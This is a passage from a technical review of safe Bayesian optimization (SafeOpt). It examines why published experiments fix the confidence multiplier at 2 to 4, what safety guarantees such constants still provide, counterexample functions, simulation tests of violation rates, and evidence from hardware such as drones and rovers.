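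The multiplier in the first SafeOpt experiments is unknown because Sui and colleagues did not report their 2015 settings in full. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that Sui and colleagues used some heuristic. There is a further hint in the rover paper, where Turchetta and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as recommending that users compute the safe set directly from the intervals, which departs from the algorithm in the theorem.

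Fiedler and colleagues also report a multiplier of 3 in a 2019 paper by Helwa and colleagues and in a 2021 paper by Baumann and colleagues. They found a multiplier of 4 in the 2022 version of a study that Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) later published in a journal. That study addresses SafeOpt's inability to reach the best input when an unsafe gap separates that input from the region where the search starts. The table collects these values, and those for Helwa, Baumann and Sukhija rely on the account by Fiedler and colleagues.

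| Work | Year | System | Multiplier | Reason for the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 2009 | Random functions, no safety limit | 2.0 rising to 3.1 | Better search in cross-validation |
| Sui and colleagues | 2015 | Spinal cord stimulation data and other tests | Not fully reported | Unknown |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2015 | Position controller of a real drone | 2 | None for the number itself; they advise conservative kernel settings |
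| Turchetta and colleagues | 2016 | Simulated Mars rover | 2, or 1.41 as printed | Safety at each iteration, not over the whole run |
| Helwa and colleagues | 2019 | SafeOpt-type method | 3 | Theoretical bounds too conservative |
| Baumann and colleagues | 2021 | Safe robot learning | 3 | Theoretical bounds too conservative |
| Sukhija and colleagues | 2022 | Safe learning for dynamical systems | 4 | Theoretical bounds too conservative |
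| Kim and colleagues | 2022 | Two standard test functions | 2 | Mostly standard settings from the original papers |

For Helwa, Baumann and Sukhija, the last column gives Fiedler and colleagues' general explanation for such constants, which may not be each team's own reason.

The benchmark by Kim and colleagues shows how a fixed multiplier can become a convention. They compared SafeOpt and three related algorithms with two evolutionary algorithms, and used β = 2 for all four Gaussian process algorithms. They describe most of their settings as the standard ones from the original papers, but the original SafeOpt theorem prescribes nothing close to 2, so the standard they followed comes from later experiments. For their grid of 250,000 inputs and 100 evaluations per run, the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues with δ = 0.1 would give a multiplier of 5.5 at the first step and 7.0 at the last,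 even if the test functions had been draws from the prior.

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, every existing implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic in place of a valid multiplier. Some of these implementations had already been used on real hardware. Besides the drone, one variant had tuned a particle accelerator.

### Why authors fix the value

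The main reason is that the classical values are unusable. In the running example, neither formula, as published, can certify even an input that the algorithm has just measured. An engineer who uses such a value learns nothing from the experiment and must go back to tuning by hand or using an optimizer with no safety check. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that, on their drone, ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with the gains (0.1, 0.1), which make the controller unstable. A search with β = 2 is a large improvement on that, even without a theorem to justify it.

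Turchetta and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the whole run fixes the total probability of failure, and every step beyond the known safe set uses up some of it, so the longer an agent explores, the more cautious each step has to be. They chose a multiplier that aims at safety in each iteration instead, and they point out that Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) made the same assumption in earlier work on safe exploration. This is coherent, and many engineers would accept a known risk per trial. But safety in each iteration is a weaker claim than the one in their theorem, and a reader who remembers only the theorem will overestimate the safety of the experiment.

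Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on the kernel for caution. They concede that it may be difficult to find settings that describe the unknown function perfectly, but argue that it is usually possible to find conservative ones, meaning a large prior variance, a large noise variance and short length scales. A larger prior standard deviation, with λ scaled to match, does widen every interval just as a larger multiplier would. But to make β = 2 as cautious as the rescaled 2017 value of 20.2 in the running example, the user would have to make the prior standard deviation ten times larger, and the search would stall just as it does with the large multiplier. The user also still has to judge how large a prior standard deviation is enough.

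The last reason is that the experiments had no safety failures. The drone never flew with gains that scored below the threshold in its 30 experiments, and the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe move. These results are weak evidence about the probability of failure over a whole run. The 30 flights belong to one run, and one run without a failure is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any failure probability up to 95%. The rover result also came partly from tuning, since Turchetta and colleagues write that they had to tune the kernel settings to make the exploration both safe and satisfactory.

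Fiedler and colleagues accept that fixed constants can be useful heuristics, but object that they cannot be tuned under a hard safety constraint. The multiplier is the main protection from the first trial, so an engineer cannot start with 2 and move to 3 after a crash. In their simulations with β = 2, more than a quarter of runs included unsafe queries. An engineer who takes a constant from the table is therefore assuming that the new system resembles the earlier ones in noise, smoothness and how well the kernel describes it. There is no safe way to check this assumption on the machine.

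## Working out what a fixed multiplier still guarantees

The published safety theorems don't apply to a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4, but users can still calculate weaker guarantees, which depend on their assumptions about f. If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior, a multiplier of 3 or 4 keeps the risk of a 20-query run below 3%. If f is a fixed function of bounded norm, the same multiplier guarantees safety only when the norm is small.

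### The risk of a single query

Suppose that f is drawn from exactly the prior the algorithm uses, and that the noise is normal with variance λ. Suppose also that the algorithm recomputes the safe set from the current posterior at every step and queries x only if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h. We can then bound the risk as follows.

1. Given the data so far, f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) at every input x.
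2. The algorithm chooses its next input from the data alone, so this distribution also holds at the chosen input.
3. The chosen input passed the test, so h lies at least β standard deviations below μ(x). The probability that f(x) < h is therefore at most Φ(−β), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −β.
4. By the union bound, a run of T queries contains an unsafe one with probability at most TΦ(−β).

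| Multiplier | Risk per query | Run of 20 | Run of 100 | Longest run with total risk up to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3% | 46% | no guarantee | 2 queries |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.7% | 13.5% | 37 queries |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1,578 queries |

The algorithm favours inputs that look good, and lucky measurements can make a bad input look good. If the prior is exact, step 2 still holds, because the posterior does not depend on how the algorithm chose its inputs.

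Berkenkamp and colleagues write that a constant multiplier "roughly corresponds to bounding the failure probability per iteration". The bound on the total failure probability grows with each query, so a safety claim that rests on a constant is incomplete without the number of queries. With β = 2, the bound is 68% for 30 queries, the length of the drone experiment. It passes 100% at 44 queries, far fewer than the 525 iterations of the Mars rover experiment.

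The real risk can be lower than the upper limit TΦ(−β). If the noise is negligible, each measurement shows whether the query was safe, and the bound tightens to 1 − (1 − Φ(−β))^T, or 37% for 20 queries with β = 2. A query carries the full risk Φ(−β) only if its lower confidence bound is exactly h. Many queries come close to this limit early in a run, because SafeOpt prefers the most uncertain safe inputs, which according to Berkenkamp and colleagues typically lie on the boundary of the safe set. Later, when the algorithm refines the best input it has found, the predicted value is often many standard deviations above the threshold, so the risk is negligible.

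With q safety functions, the bound becomes qTΦ(−β), and it covers only the functions the user has modelled. In one drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a limit on tracking error as the only safety function. The algorithm moved towards aggressive controllers that tracked well, and the researchers stopped the run after a serious crash. Adding a second safety function, which limited angular velocity, kept the drone safe. No multiplier would have fixed the first setup, because the controllers that led to the crash met its only safety limit.

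### Covering every input takes a larger multiplier

The argument above applies only to the inputs that the algorithm queries, so it does not show that every member of the safe set is safe. If the safe set contains 200 inputs and β is 2, up to 4.6 of them may be unsafe on average. An engineer who treats the final safe set as a certified list of safe settings is therefore relying on a much stronger claim than the argument proves.

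Covering all inputs at all steps requires a union bound over both inputs and steps. With 1,000 inputs, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the tail bound exp(−c²/2) that Srinivas and colleagues use gives a multiplier of √(2 ln(1,000 × 20/0.05)) = 5.1. Using exact normal tails lowers this to 4.7. Either multiplier holds for any number of queries per step and any later use of the safe set, while 2.8 is enough under the per-query argument for the same δ.

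This difference also appears in published algorithms. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) assumes that the reward and the safety function are draws from known priors. Its algorithm recomputes the safe set from the current posterior without a Lipschitz constant, using a multiplier that covers all inputs, all steps and both functions. With the paper's simulation settings (100 inputs, 500 rounds, δ = 0.01), this multiplier rises from 4.6 to 6.8. Under the same assumptions, a constant of 4.1 would be enough to keep all 500 queries safe with probability 99%. The rest of the multiplier is used to prove that the algorithm finds good inputs.

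So a user who believes the prior can legitimately use a constant multiplier, provided it is calculated from the planned number of queries. Solving TΦ(−β) = δ for β with δ = 0.01 gives 3.3 for T = 20 queries and 3.7 for T = 100.

### Where the simple argument fails

Several common features of implementations break one of its steps.

**Refitted kernels.** If the algorithm re-estimates the kernel during the run, f(x) no longer has the distribution that step 1 requires. If a refit halves a prior standard deviation that was correct, the risk of a boundary query far from the data rises from 2.3% to 16% with β = 2, from 0.13% to 6.7% with β = 3 and from 0.003% to 2.3% with β = 4, so the risk grows by a larger factor when β is larger.

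Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the kernel fixed throughout the run because, they warn, estimating its settings by maximum likelihood from data that the algorithm itself selected is known to give poor results, and the true function may then lie outside the intervals. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that intervals are well calibrated only if f is a draw from the prior or if the user chooses the kernel with the help of measured values. Both points are right, and a user who has data from a similar machine can satisfy both by fitting the kernel to those data and freezing it before the first trial.

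Refitting the kernel's smoothness also tends to remove the protection that a cautiously rough kernel provides. *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2022) proves that, as the data grow, maximum likelihood cannot settle on a kernel rougher than the function being learned.

**Wrong noise variance.** The posterior must use the real noise variance. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) argues that assuming normal noise is no more restrictive in practice than requiring the user to know an upper bound on the noise, as many frequentist theorems do. But even when the noise is normal, understating its variance raises the risk. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 (a variance of 0.04) and the user enters λ = 0.01, the risk at an input measured once is again about 16% with β = 2.

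**Safe sets carried over from earlier steps.** The 2015 SafeOpt algorithm never removes an input from its safe set. Suppose an input enters with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.3 when h is 0 and β is 2, and later measurements nearby change the prediction to μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. Its risk of being unsafe is now Φ(−1), or 16%. A rule that uses only the current posterior drops the input, but the original algorithm may still query it. The union bound must then count every input ever admitted, not just those queried. With β = 3, the bound is 27% for 200 admissions, compared with 2.7% for 20 queries.

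The original algorithm can add an input to the safe set because of the lower bound at a neighbour, using a Lipschitz constant L as a cap on the slope. If the cap holds, the new input is unsafe only if the neighbour's true value lies below its lower bound, which still has probability at most Φ(−β) under the current posterior. But no fixed L caps the slope of every draw from a Gaussian process. Under a squared exponential kernel with prior standard deviation 1 and length scale l, the slope at any one input is normal with standard deviation 1/l, so it exceeds 2/l in size with probability 4.6%. The probability that it does so somewhere in the domain is higher, and the user has to add that probability to TΦ(−β).

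**A threshold on the measurement.** Kim and colleagues apply h to the noisy measurement, so the relevant standard deviation is √(σ² + λ). Where σ equals the noise standard deviation, the risk of a boundary query with β = 2 is 7.9%, more than three times the value in the table. Their benchmark included both the original SafeOpt rule and the rule that uses only the current posterior. Even with a matching prior, the per-query argument would apply only to the second rule.

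### Fixed functions: inverting the log-determinant bound

For a fixed function, the user can run the theory backwards and ask which norms a given constant covers. The log-determinant bound, the valid multiplier that uses the kernel matrix K of the collected data, is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Solving for B gives the largest norm that a fixed β certifies:

B = β − (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

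If R² = λ and δ = 0.01, then before any data the determinant is 1 and the noise term is √(2 ln 100) = 3.03. A multiplier of 2 or 3 is smaller than this, so the formula gives no guarantee for any function, even one that is zero everywhere. To get any guarantee from the formula, the user would have to accept a δ above 1.1% for β = 3, or above 13.5% for β = 2.

Before the first measurement, a multiplier of 4 guarantees safety only for functions with norm up to 0.97. With k(x, x) = 1, such a function stays within 0.97 prior standard deviations of zero. One measurement with λ = 0.01 adds ln 101 = 4.6 under the square root and lowers the limit to 0.28. After two well-separated measurements the noise term is 4.29, which exceeds 4, so the guarantee covers no function. If the algorithm measures only the seed, the limit stays above zero for eight measurements and disappears at the ninth. In the running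 example, a function of norm 10 needs a multiplier of 20.1 with 20 measurements.

Inflating λ shrinks the noise term. With λ = 1 and R = 0.1, the factor R/√λ is 0.1, and the noise term after the 20 measurements of the running example is only 0.48. A multiplier of 2 then certifies norms up to 1.5, but the intervals at the measured inputs are much wider.

The log-determinant bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If β is too small to satisfy it, the function may still lie inside the intervals, because the proof covers every function of the assumed norm, every input and a run of any length. To show that a constant is unsafe, one has to find a function for which it fails.

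### A function that defeats the multiplier

Such a function is easy to write down when the measurements have no noise. Suppose that the algorithm has taken some measurements, all equal to zero, and that x is an input it has not tried. Let kₜ(·, x) be the posterior covariance between x and the other inputs, computed with λ = 0, and let

f = −B kₜ(·, x)/σ(x)

This function is zero at every measured input, so it agrees with all the data. Its value at x is −Bσ(x), because kₜ(x, x) = σ²(x). Its norm is B, since Kanagawa and colleagues show that σ(x) is the RKHS norm of kₜ(·, x).

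When every observation is zero, the posterior mean is zero everywhere and the lower bound at x is −βσ(x). If the threshold is h = −βσ(x), the algorithm certifies x. The true value there is −Bσ(x), which is below h whenever B is larger than β.

For example, take a squared exponential kernel with k(x, x) = 1, one reading of zero at the seed, and an input x half a length scale away. At x, σ is 0.47. With β = 2 and a threshold of −0.94, x counts as safe, but a function of norm 10 can equal −4.7 there. A multiplier below 10 can therefore fail for a function of norm 10 as badly near the seed, where safe learning begins, as in the earlier example of a bump far from the data.

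Without noise, every run gives the same readings and the same queries, so the probability of failure for this function is 100%. SafeOpt also tends to choose inputs like x, because it looks for the safe input with the widest confidence interval, which is where βσ(x) almost reaches the distance to the threshold.

Conversely, if there is no noise, a function of norm at most β always stays within its confidence intervals, however many measurements the algorithm takes. Choosing β = 2 without noise therefore amounts to assuming that the function has norm at most 2. The function that swings from 1 to −1 between two nearby inputs has norm at least 6.3, so it violates this assumption.

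When measurements are noisy, part of σ covers the noise, which leaves less to cover the error due to the function's shape. *Posterior Contraction Rates for Matérn Gaussian Processes on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023) shows that, for normal noise of variance λ and measurement inputs fixed in advance, σ²(x) exactly equals the largest mean squared error of the posterior mean at x over all functions of norm up to 1. This error is the sum of a squared bias b² and a noise variance s², so b² + s² = σ². For a function of norm B, the bias is at most Bb, and the true value falls below the lower bound with probability at most Φ(−(βσ − Bb)/s). The worst split between bias and noise has b = (B/β)σ, which makes this probability at most Φ(−√(β² − B²)).

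| Norm of f | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.23% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are worst-case probabilities for a single input chosen before seeing the data. They do not carry over to a full SafeOpt run, because the algorithm chooses inputs according to the readings. For a fixed function this selection increases the risk, because the noise that raises the prediction at x also leads the algorithm to pick x. The table still helps bound the risk of the first step away from the seed, if the user fixed the number of seed measurements in advance. With 1,000 candidate inputs, β = 4 and norm 1, the union bound limits that risk to about 5%. Later steps need bounds that allow for adaptive choices, such as the log-determinant bound.

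### Exploration and optimality

The SafeOpt theorems cover optimality as well as safety. In the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the algorithm recommends, after a finite number of experiments, an input whose value is within a chosen accuracy of the best it could safely reach. This guarantee is more fragile than the safety guarantee, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that full exploration becomes difficult to prove without the Lipschitz constant. A direct implementation with β = 2 therefore lacks the optimality guarantee both because its safe set rule omits the Lipschitz constant and because its β is not the theoretical value.

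The per-query argument cannot restore the optimality guarantee. It covers the queried input because the data determine which input that is, but the best input depends on f itself, so its true value is likely to be unusually high compared with its prediction. Suppose 1,000 inputs with uncorrelated values remain untried, f is a draw from the prior with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is so low that all the inputs count as safe. With β = 2, each has an upper bound of 2, but the best of them has a value of about 3.2 on average. At least one true value exceeds its upper bound with near certainty for β = 2, with probability 74% for β = 3 and 3% for β = 4. With β = 2, once the algorithm has found an input with a lower bound of 2.1, it rules out the untried ones as maximizers, although a better one almost certainly exists among them.

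Proofs about optimization speed have the same problem. They bound the regret, which is the total reward lost by not querying the best input from the start. Most need intervals that stay valid over an unlimited run, so their multiplier grows, as in the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) sharpens the regret bound for the squared exponential kernel and still uses a multiplier that changes with time. But *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (2023) constructs functions on which GP-UCB incurs substantial regret because the polynomially growing multipliers that many analyses assume keep it from ruling out inferior inputs fast enough.

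The one published regret guarantee for a constant multiplier applies to functions that change over time. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) covers a function that drifts each round towards a fresh draw from the prior, at a rate ε. The analysis allows a failure probability δ in each round instead of requiring all intervals to hold at once. The loss in a failed round is at most the gap between the function's highest and lowest values, so over T rounds failures add at most a term proportional to Tδ to the expected regret.

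A term that grows with T would be a serious problem for a fixed function, because the average loss per round would never vanish, but it matters less for a drifting function, where some loss in every round is generally unavoidable. Drift also prevents the algorithm from staying wrong forever, because old measurements lose weight and σ increases again at inputs the algorithm has not sampled recently.

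Two details limit how far this result supports small constants. First, the required multiplier is √(2(ln(6/δ) + d ln τ)), where τ^d is the size of a grid used in the proof. With δ = 0.01, two dimensions and τ = 10, it is 4.7. The square of the constant that Mandl and Kekkonen's bound suggests also grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) as the drift slows, so the constant grows without bound as the drift approaches zero. Second, the proof relies on averaging. A missed interval reduces GP-UCB's reward, which good rounds can make up for, but later flights cannot undo a drone crash.

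For safe learning, Amani and colleagues prove a regret bound with a growing multiplier, but their algorithm must first explore a sufficiently rich seed set for a number of rounds proportional to the square of the multiplier. In their simulations, a version that skipped this phase never expanded its safe set properly, and its regret grew almost linearly. A larger multiplier alone therefore does not restore the optimality guarantee.

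### Why constants often work

A function of norm 10 can easily violate the confidence bounds at β = 2, but many experiments with small constants went well, partly because most functions of a given norm are far from the worst case. At uncorrelated inputs with k(x, x) = 1, the squared norm is the sum of the squared function values. A typical function spreads its norm over many inputs, while the worst function puts it all into one untried input.

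Suppose f has norm 10 and is otherwise random, with every direction equally likely. If the domain consists of 20 uncorrelated inputs, the value at an untried input is below −2 with probability 19%. With 100 inputs this probability is 2.2%, about the same as for a draw from the prior, and with 400 inputs it is 0.003%. So the risk of using β = 2 depends on the number of uncorrelated inputs as well as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues saw β = 2 fail in simulations with functions of norm 10 on a domain about 28 length scales wide, which is probably closest to the 20-input case.

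Statisticians have studied how often Gaussian process intervals contain a fixed function when data are plentiful. This depends mainly on whether the prior is rougher or smoother than the function. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2017) shows that the intervals are moderately conservative if the prior is rougher. In one dimension, with inputs spread uniformly at random, the probability that a 95% interval contains the true value approaches 97.6% for a prior of smoothness 2 and 96.9% for smoothness 3. This is equivalent to a multiplier 10 to 15% larger, so a multiplier of 2 would act like one of about 2.3, still far below 10. The result assumes that the algorithm does not choose the inputs.

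A prior that is too smooth can make the intervals severely overconfident. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (2013) summarizes earlier work in which such priors led to coverage of zero. *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (2011), which studies data that show the function only indirectly, explains that the posterior mean is biased while σ is too small, so the intervals stay overconfident even as the amount of data grows without limit. The squared exponential kernel is a risky default because its sample functions are infinitely smooth, which makes it too smooth for any function with a kink or a limited number of derivatives.

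The kernel assumptions in the drone experiments were cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected the linear controller's performance to be a roughly quadratic function of its gains, which is very smooth, but modelled it with a Matérn kernel of smoothness 1.5, which allows rougher functions. For a nonlinear controller, they deliberately chose short length scales to encourage cautious exploration, and the settings turned out to be conservative for the real drone.

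Short length scales are effective because they widen the intervals close to the data, where a safe algorithm takes its steps. Suppose the true length scale is l and the algorithm considers an input l/4 away from a noise-free measurement. With the correct squared exponential kernel, σ is 0.25. With half the length scale, σ is 0.47, so β = 2 gives an interval as wide as β = 3.8 would under the correct kernel. If the user overestimates the length scale by a factor of two, σ falls to 0.12, and a multiplier of 2 protects the system no better than a multiplier of 1 would under the correct kernel.

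## Testing a fixed multiplier for violations

In a simulation, the user knows the true function and can count how often a fixed multiplier fails. Fiedler and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2021. As far as they knew, earlier experiments had either tested only complete optimization algorithms or used test functions that did not come from an RKHS. Their 2024 study added a second stage that runs SafeOpt and counts unsafe queries.

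### The procedure

1. Fix the kernel, λ, β, the rule for the safe set and the number of queries exactly as planned for the real run, and use the same code.
2. Choose a norm B and generate at least 100 functions that have it. One method adds up kernel bumps with random centres and random weights, computes the norm of the sum, and rescales the weights until the norm is B.
3. For each function, draw many data sets. Each one combines random inputs, the function's values there and fresh noise. Compute μ and σ for each data set.
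4. Compare f with μ ± βσ on a fine grid. Count a bound violation if f lies outside at even one grid point.
5. Give each function a safety threshold and a safe seed, and run the whole algorithm many times with fresh noise. Count a safety violation if any query has a true value below h.
6. Compute the share of failed runs for each function separately, then report the average, the median and the worst function. Also report how many runs never left the seed, because those runs are safe for a trivial reason.

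A threshold far below most of the function's values makes any algorithm look safe. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues set the threshold h at 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value. If the values roughly follow a normal distribution, about 42% of the inputs are unsafe.

The norm in step 2 is the hardest choice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a norm bound from their usual prior knowledge. The user can instead repeat the test with norms of, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and report the largest norm at which the multiplier passes. Other engineers can then judge whether their own system is likely to be rougher than functions with that norm.

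### Bound violations with a multiplier of 2

In the 2024 study, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 from a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14, and drew 10,000 data sets for each. Each data set had 100 measurements at random inputs between 0 and 1, with normal noise of variance 0.01. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel and noise variance, so the multiplier was the only setting that departed from the theory. On average, a function left its interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

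Some violations would occur even for functions drawn from the prior, because the test requires the function to lie inside the interval at every grid point. If the domain behaved like ten independent locations, each with a 95.45% probability of the function lying inside its interval, the function would be inside at all ten only 63% of the time.

The standard deviation is larger than the average because the functions differ so much. It is not a margin of error. If every function had the same 27% chance of a violation, the standard deviation would be only about 45. With an average of 2,727, it cannot exceed 4,453, which would require some functions to fail in every data set and all others in none. The observed 3,882 is close to this maximum, so most functions probably failed rarely, while a minority failed nearly every time. If the failure rates follow a beta distribution (a standard model for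 proportions) with the same average and standard deviation, the median function's failure rate is about 1%.

An engineer with one machine is dealing with only one function. Few of the 100 functions have a violation rate near the 27% average, and a test of β = 2 on one or two functions could easily show almost no violations.

The two published versions describe the test differently. In the March 2024 preprint, Fiedler and colleagues drew the inputs from [0, 1] but checked the intervals on [−2, 2]. Three quarters of the checked domain would then have contained no data, and part of the failure rate would come from extrapolation. Far from the data, μ is 0 and σ is 1, so any function whose absolute value exceeds 2 there fails in every data set, which would also explain the large spread. In the September 2024 journal version, both the inputs and the check are on [0, 1], about 7 length scales wide,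 yet the reported result is the same 2,727 ± 3,882. At least one description must be inaccurate. Until someone checks the public code, the 27% is not a reliable estimate of how often β = 2 fails near the data.

### Safety violations with a multiplier of 2

For the second stage, Fiedler and colleagues ran the original SafeOpt algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10, with β = 2. They gave it a Lipschitz constant 10% above the largest slope they found on a fine grid. Of all the runs, 3.95% included an unsafe query. On the worst function, 28.62% did. In 1.93% of the runs, the algorithm never started exploring. With a valid multiplier computed from the data, the algorithm had no violations.

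No function had a rate above 28.62%, so at least 14 of the 100 functions must have had violations to produce the average. For a user who accepts a failure probability δ of 1%, the average is 4 times that limit and the worst rate is 29 times. A frequentist guarantee applies to each function separately, so δ should be compared with the worst rate. The average matters only to a user who regards the real machine as a random draw from the same generator.

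In the main text, Fiedler and colleagues report a 28.62% failure rate for a function they generated, and an appendix explains that they selected it because it showed many violations. This is legitimate for their purpose, since one function is enough to refute a guarantee that should hold for all. The 10,000 runs determine the function's failure rate to within about one percentage point. But 28.62% is not the risk for a typical function. It is also not the highest possible risk, because a function designed to defeat the multiplier can make it fail in every run.

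Only 4% of the runs failed, compared with 27% of the data sets, partly because many bound violations never lead to an unsafe query.

The Lipschitz constant also adds a safety margin. Suppose h is 0, L is 1.1, and the lower bound at x is 0.25 although the true value is only 0.20. The algorithm admits inputs up to 0.25/1.1 = 0.227 away. If f falls from x with a slope of 0.5, its value at that distance is 0.09, which is still safe. It becomes unsafe only if f falls with an average slope of more than 0.88, close to its steepest. The SafeOpt variant without a Lipschitz constant, which is popular in robotics, lacks this margin, so the 3.95% doesn't apply to it and its rate could be higher.

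The two stages also use different data. In the first, 100 measurements cover the interval evenly. In the study's main experiments, a SafeOpt run makes 20 queries, starting at a seed and moving towards inputs where σ is large. Safety violations can therefore be more frequent than bound violations on random data, and running only the first stage does not test the algorithm.

### Wrong length scales and the choice of test functions

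In the tests above, the Gaussian process had the correct kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with a length scale four times that of the functions, which made the model much too smooth. They used Matérn kernels and computed the multiplier from the data with the supposedly correct norm of 10, so this test measures the effect of the wrong kernel, not of β = 2.

The reported rate of safety violations is 12.57% across all runs but only 9.43% (943 of 10,000 runs) on the worst function, which is impossible because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The preprint and the journal version both give these figures. If either figure is right, the worst function had violations in at least 9.43% of its runs, compared with a target of 1%.

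A failure of this size is plausible because a function's norm depends on the kernel. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and one input, quadrupling the length scale can multiply the norm by up to 4^1.5 = 8. A function with norm 10 under its own kernel can therefore have a norm of up to 80 under the model's kernel, while the algorithm still uses a norm of 10. A fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4 leaves even less margin for such an error.

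Other mismatches did less harm. When Fiedler and colleagues set the length scale to a fifth of the correct one, the search performed worse, but they report no safety violations. When they modelled Matérn functions with a squared exponential kernel of the same length scale, the search performed about as well as with the correct kernel. They suspect that the length scale matters more here than the type of kernel. A user with limited time should therefore test wrong length scales first, especially ones that are too long.

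Whether a test detects violations can depend on how the user generates the functions. In their 2021 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2 and modelled them with a length scale of 0.5. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements and counted how often the function left its confidence interval. They computed the multipliers from the data, but the values were almost constant for each δ, so the results also indicate how a fixed multiplier of about 4 behaves.

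| Allowed failure probability δ | Average multiplier | Functions that failed more often than δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 1% | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.1% | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.01% | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

They had built these functions from an orthonormal basis, a set of functions that can be combined to form every function in the RKHS. When they repeated the experiment with random weighted sums of kernel bumps, the method in step 2 of the procedure, no function failed more often than allowed. A researcher who tested only these sums would have concluded that a length scale 2.5 times too long does no harm.

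According to the 2024 study, functions from the basis look bumpier and seem to be harder for the confidence intervals. The β = 2 experiments used the basis, so functions made from kernel bumps might have given lower violation rates. Neither way of generating functions is more correct, because the theorems cover every function of the given norm. A careful test uses both and adds a few functions designed to make the intervals fail, such as −B kₜ(·, x)/σ(x) for an input x near the edge of the safe set. It also includes output from a simulator of the real machine, if one exists.

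Stenger and colleagues give related advice for Bayesian optimization benchmarks in general. They recommend several test functions and several random seeds, since a single function may match the assumptions of one method. Because the results are often skewed, they prefer the median and interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the results) to the average and standard deviation. For safety tests, the median alone would be misleading, because if a method fails in every run on a tenth of the functions and never on the rest, its median failure rate is zero.

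### How many clean runs are enough

If a run fails with probability p, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. The table gives exact values, which differ noticeably from 3/n only when n is small.

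| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting the claim that at most 1% of runs are unsafe takes about 300 clean runs, or about 470 runs in total if one fails. Only complete runs count towards these totals, so 15 runs of 20 safe queries each contain 300 safe queries but only support an upper bound of 18% on a run's failure probability.

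The same arithmetic applies to the number of test functions. If a multiplier completes 10,000 runs without a violation on each of 100 test functions, its failure probability on each tested function is at most about 0.03%, but it might still fail on up to 3% of the functions that the generator can produce. If 2% of the generator's functions are bad, a test with 20 functions has a 67% chance of including none of them. Beyond a few hundred runs per function, extra computing time is better used to test more functions.

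With only a few hundred runs per function, the highest observed failure rate is partly due to chance. If 100 functions all have a true failure rate of 4% and the user runs each one 300 times, the highest observed rate will typically be about 7%. Repeating the runs on the function with the highest rate, using fresh noise, gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

### Evidence from hardware

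Experiments on real machines can't include this many runs. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration. The systems included drones, a rotating drive, a Furuta pendulum and a legged robot.

According to the review, Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations in one of these studies, which used β = 2 on an autonomous racing car in 2019, and traced them to wrongly chosen kernel settings. If each of the 16 studies had made a single run and only this one had failed, the data would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 26% per run.

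Even this calculation may overstate safety, because teams whose machine breaks are probably less likely to publish. It may also understate safety, because some studies made several runs and engineers usually know their system well enough to choose a cautious kernel. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from the reported successes and their own simulations that SafeOpt-type algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not enforce a hard safety constraint. The hardware record supports this reading. It gives reason to expect few failures with β = 2 or 3 and a conservative kernel, but it cannot support a figure such as 99%.

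### Warning signs during a run

On the real machine the user does not know f, but every measurement tests the model. Before measuring at x, the user records μ(x) and σ(x), and afterwards computes the standardized residual

z = (y − μ(x)) / √(σ²(x) + λ)

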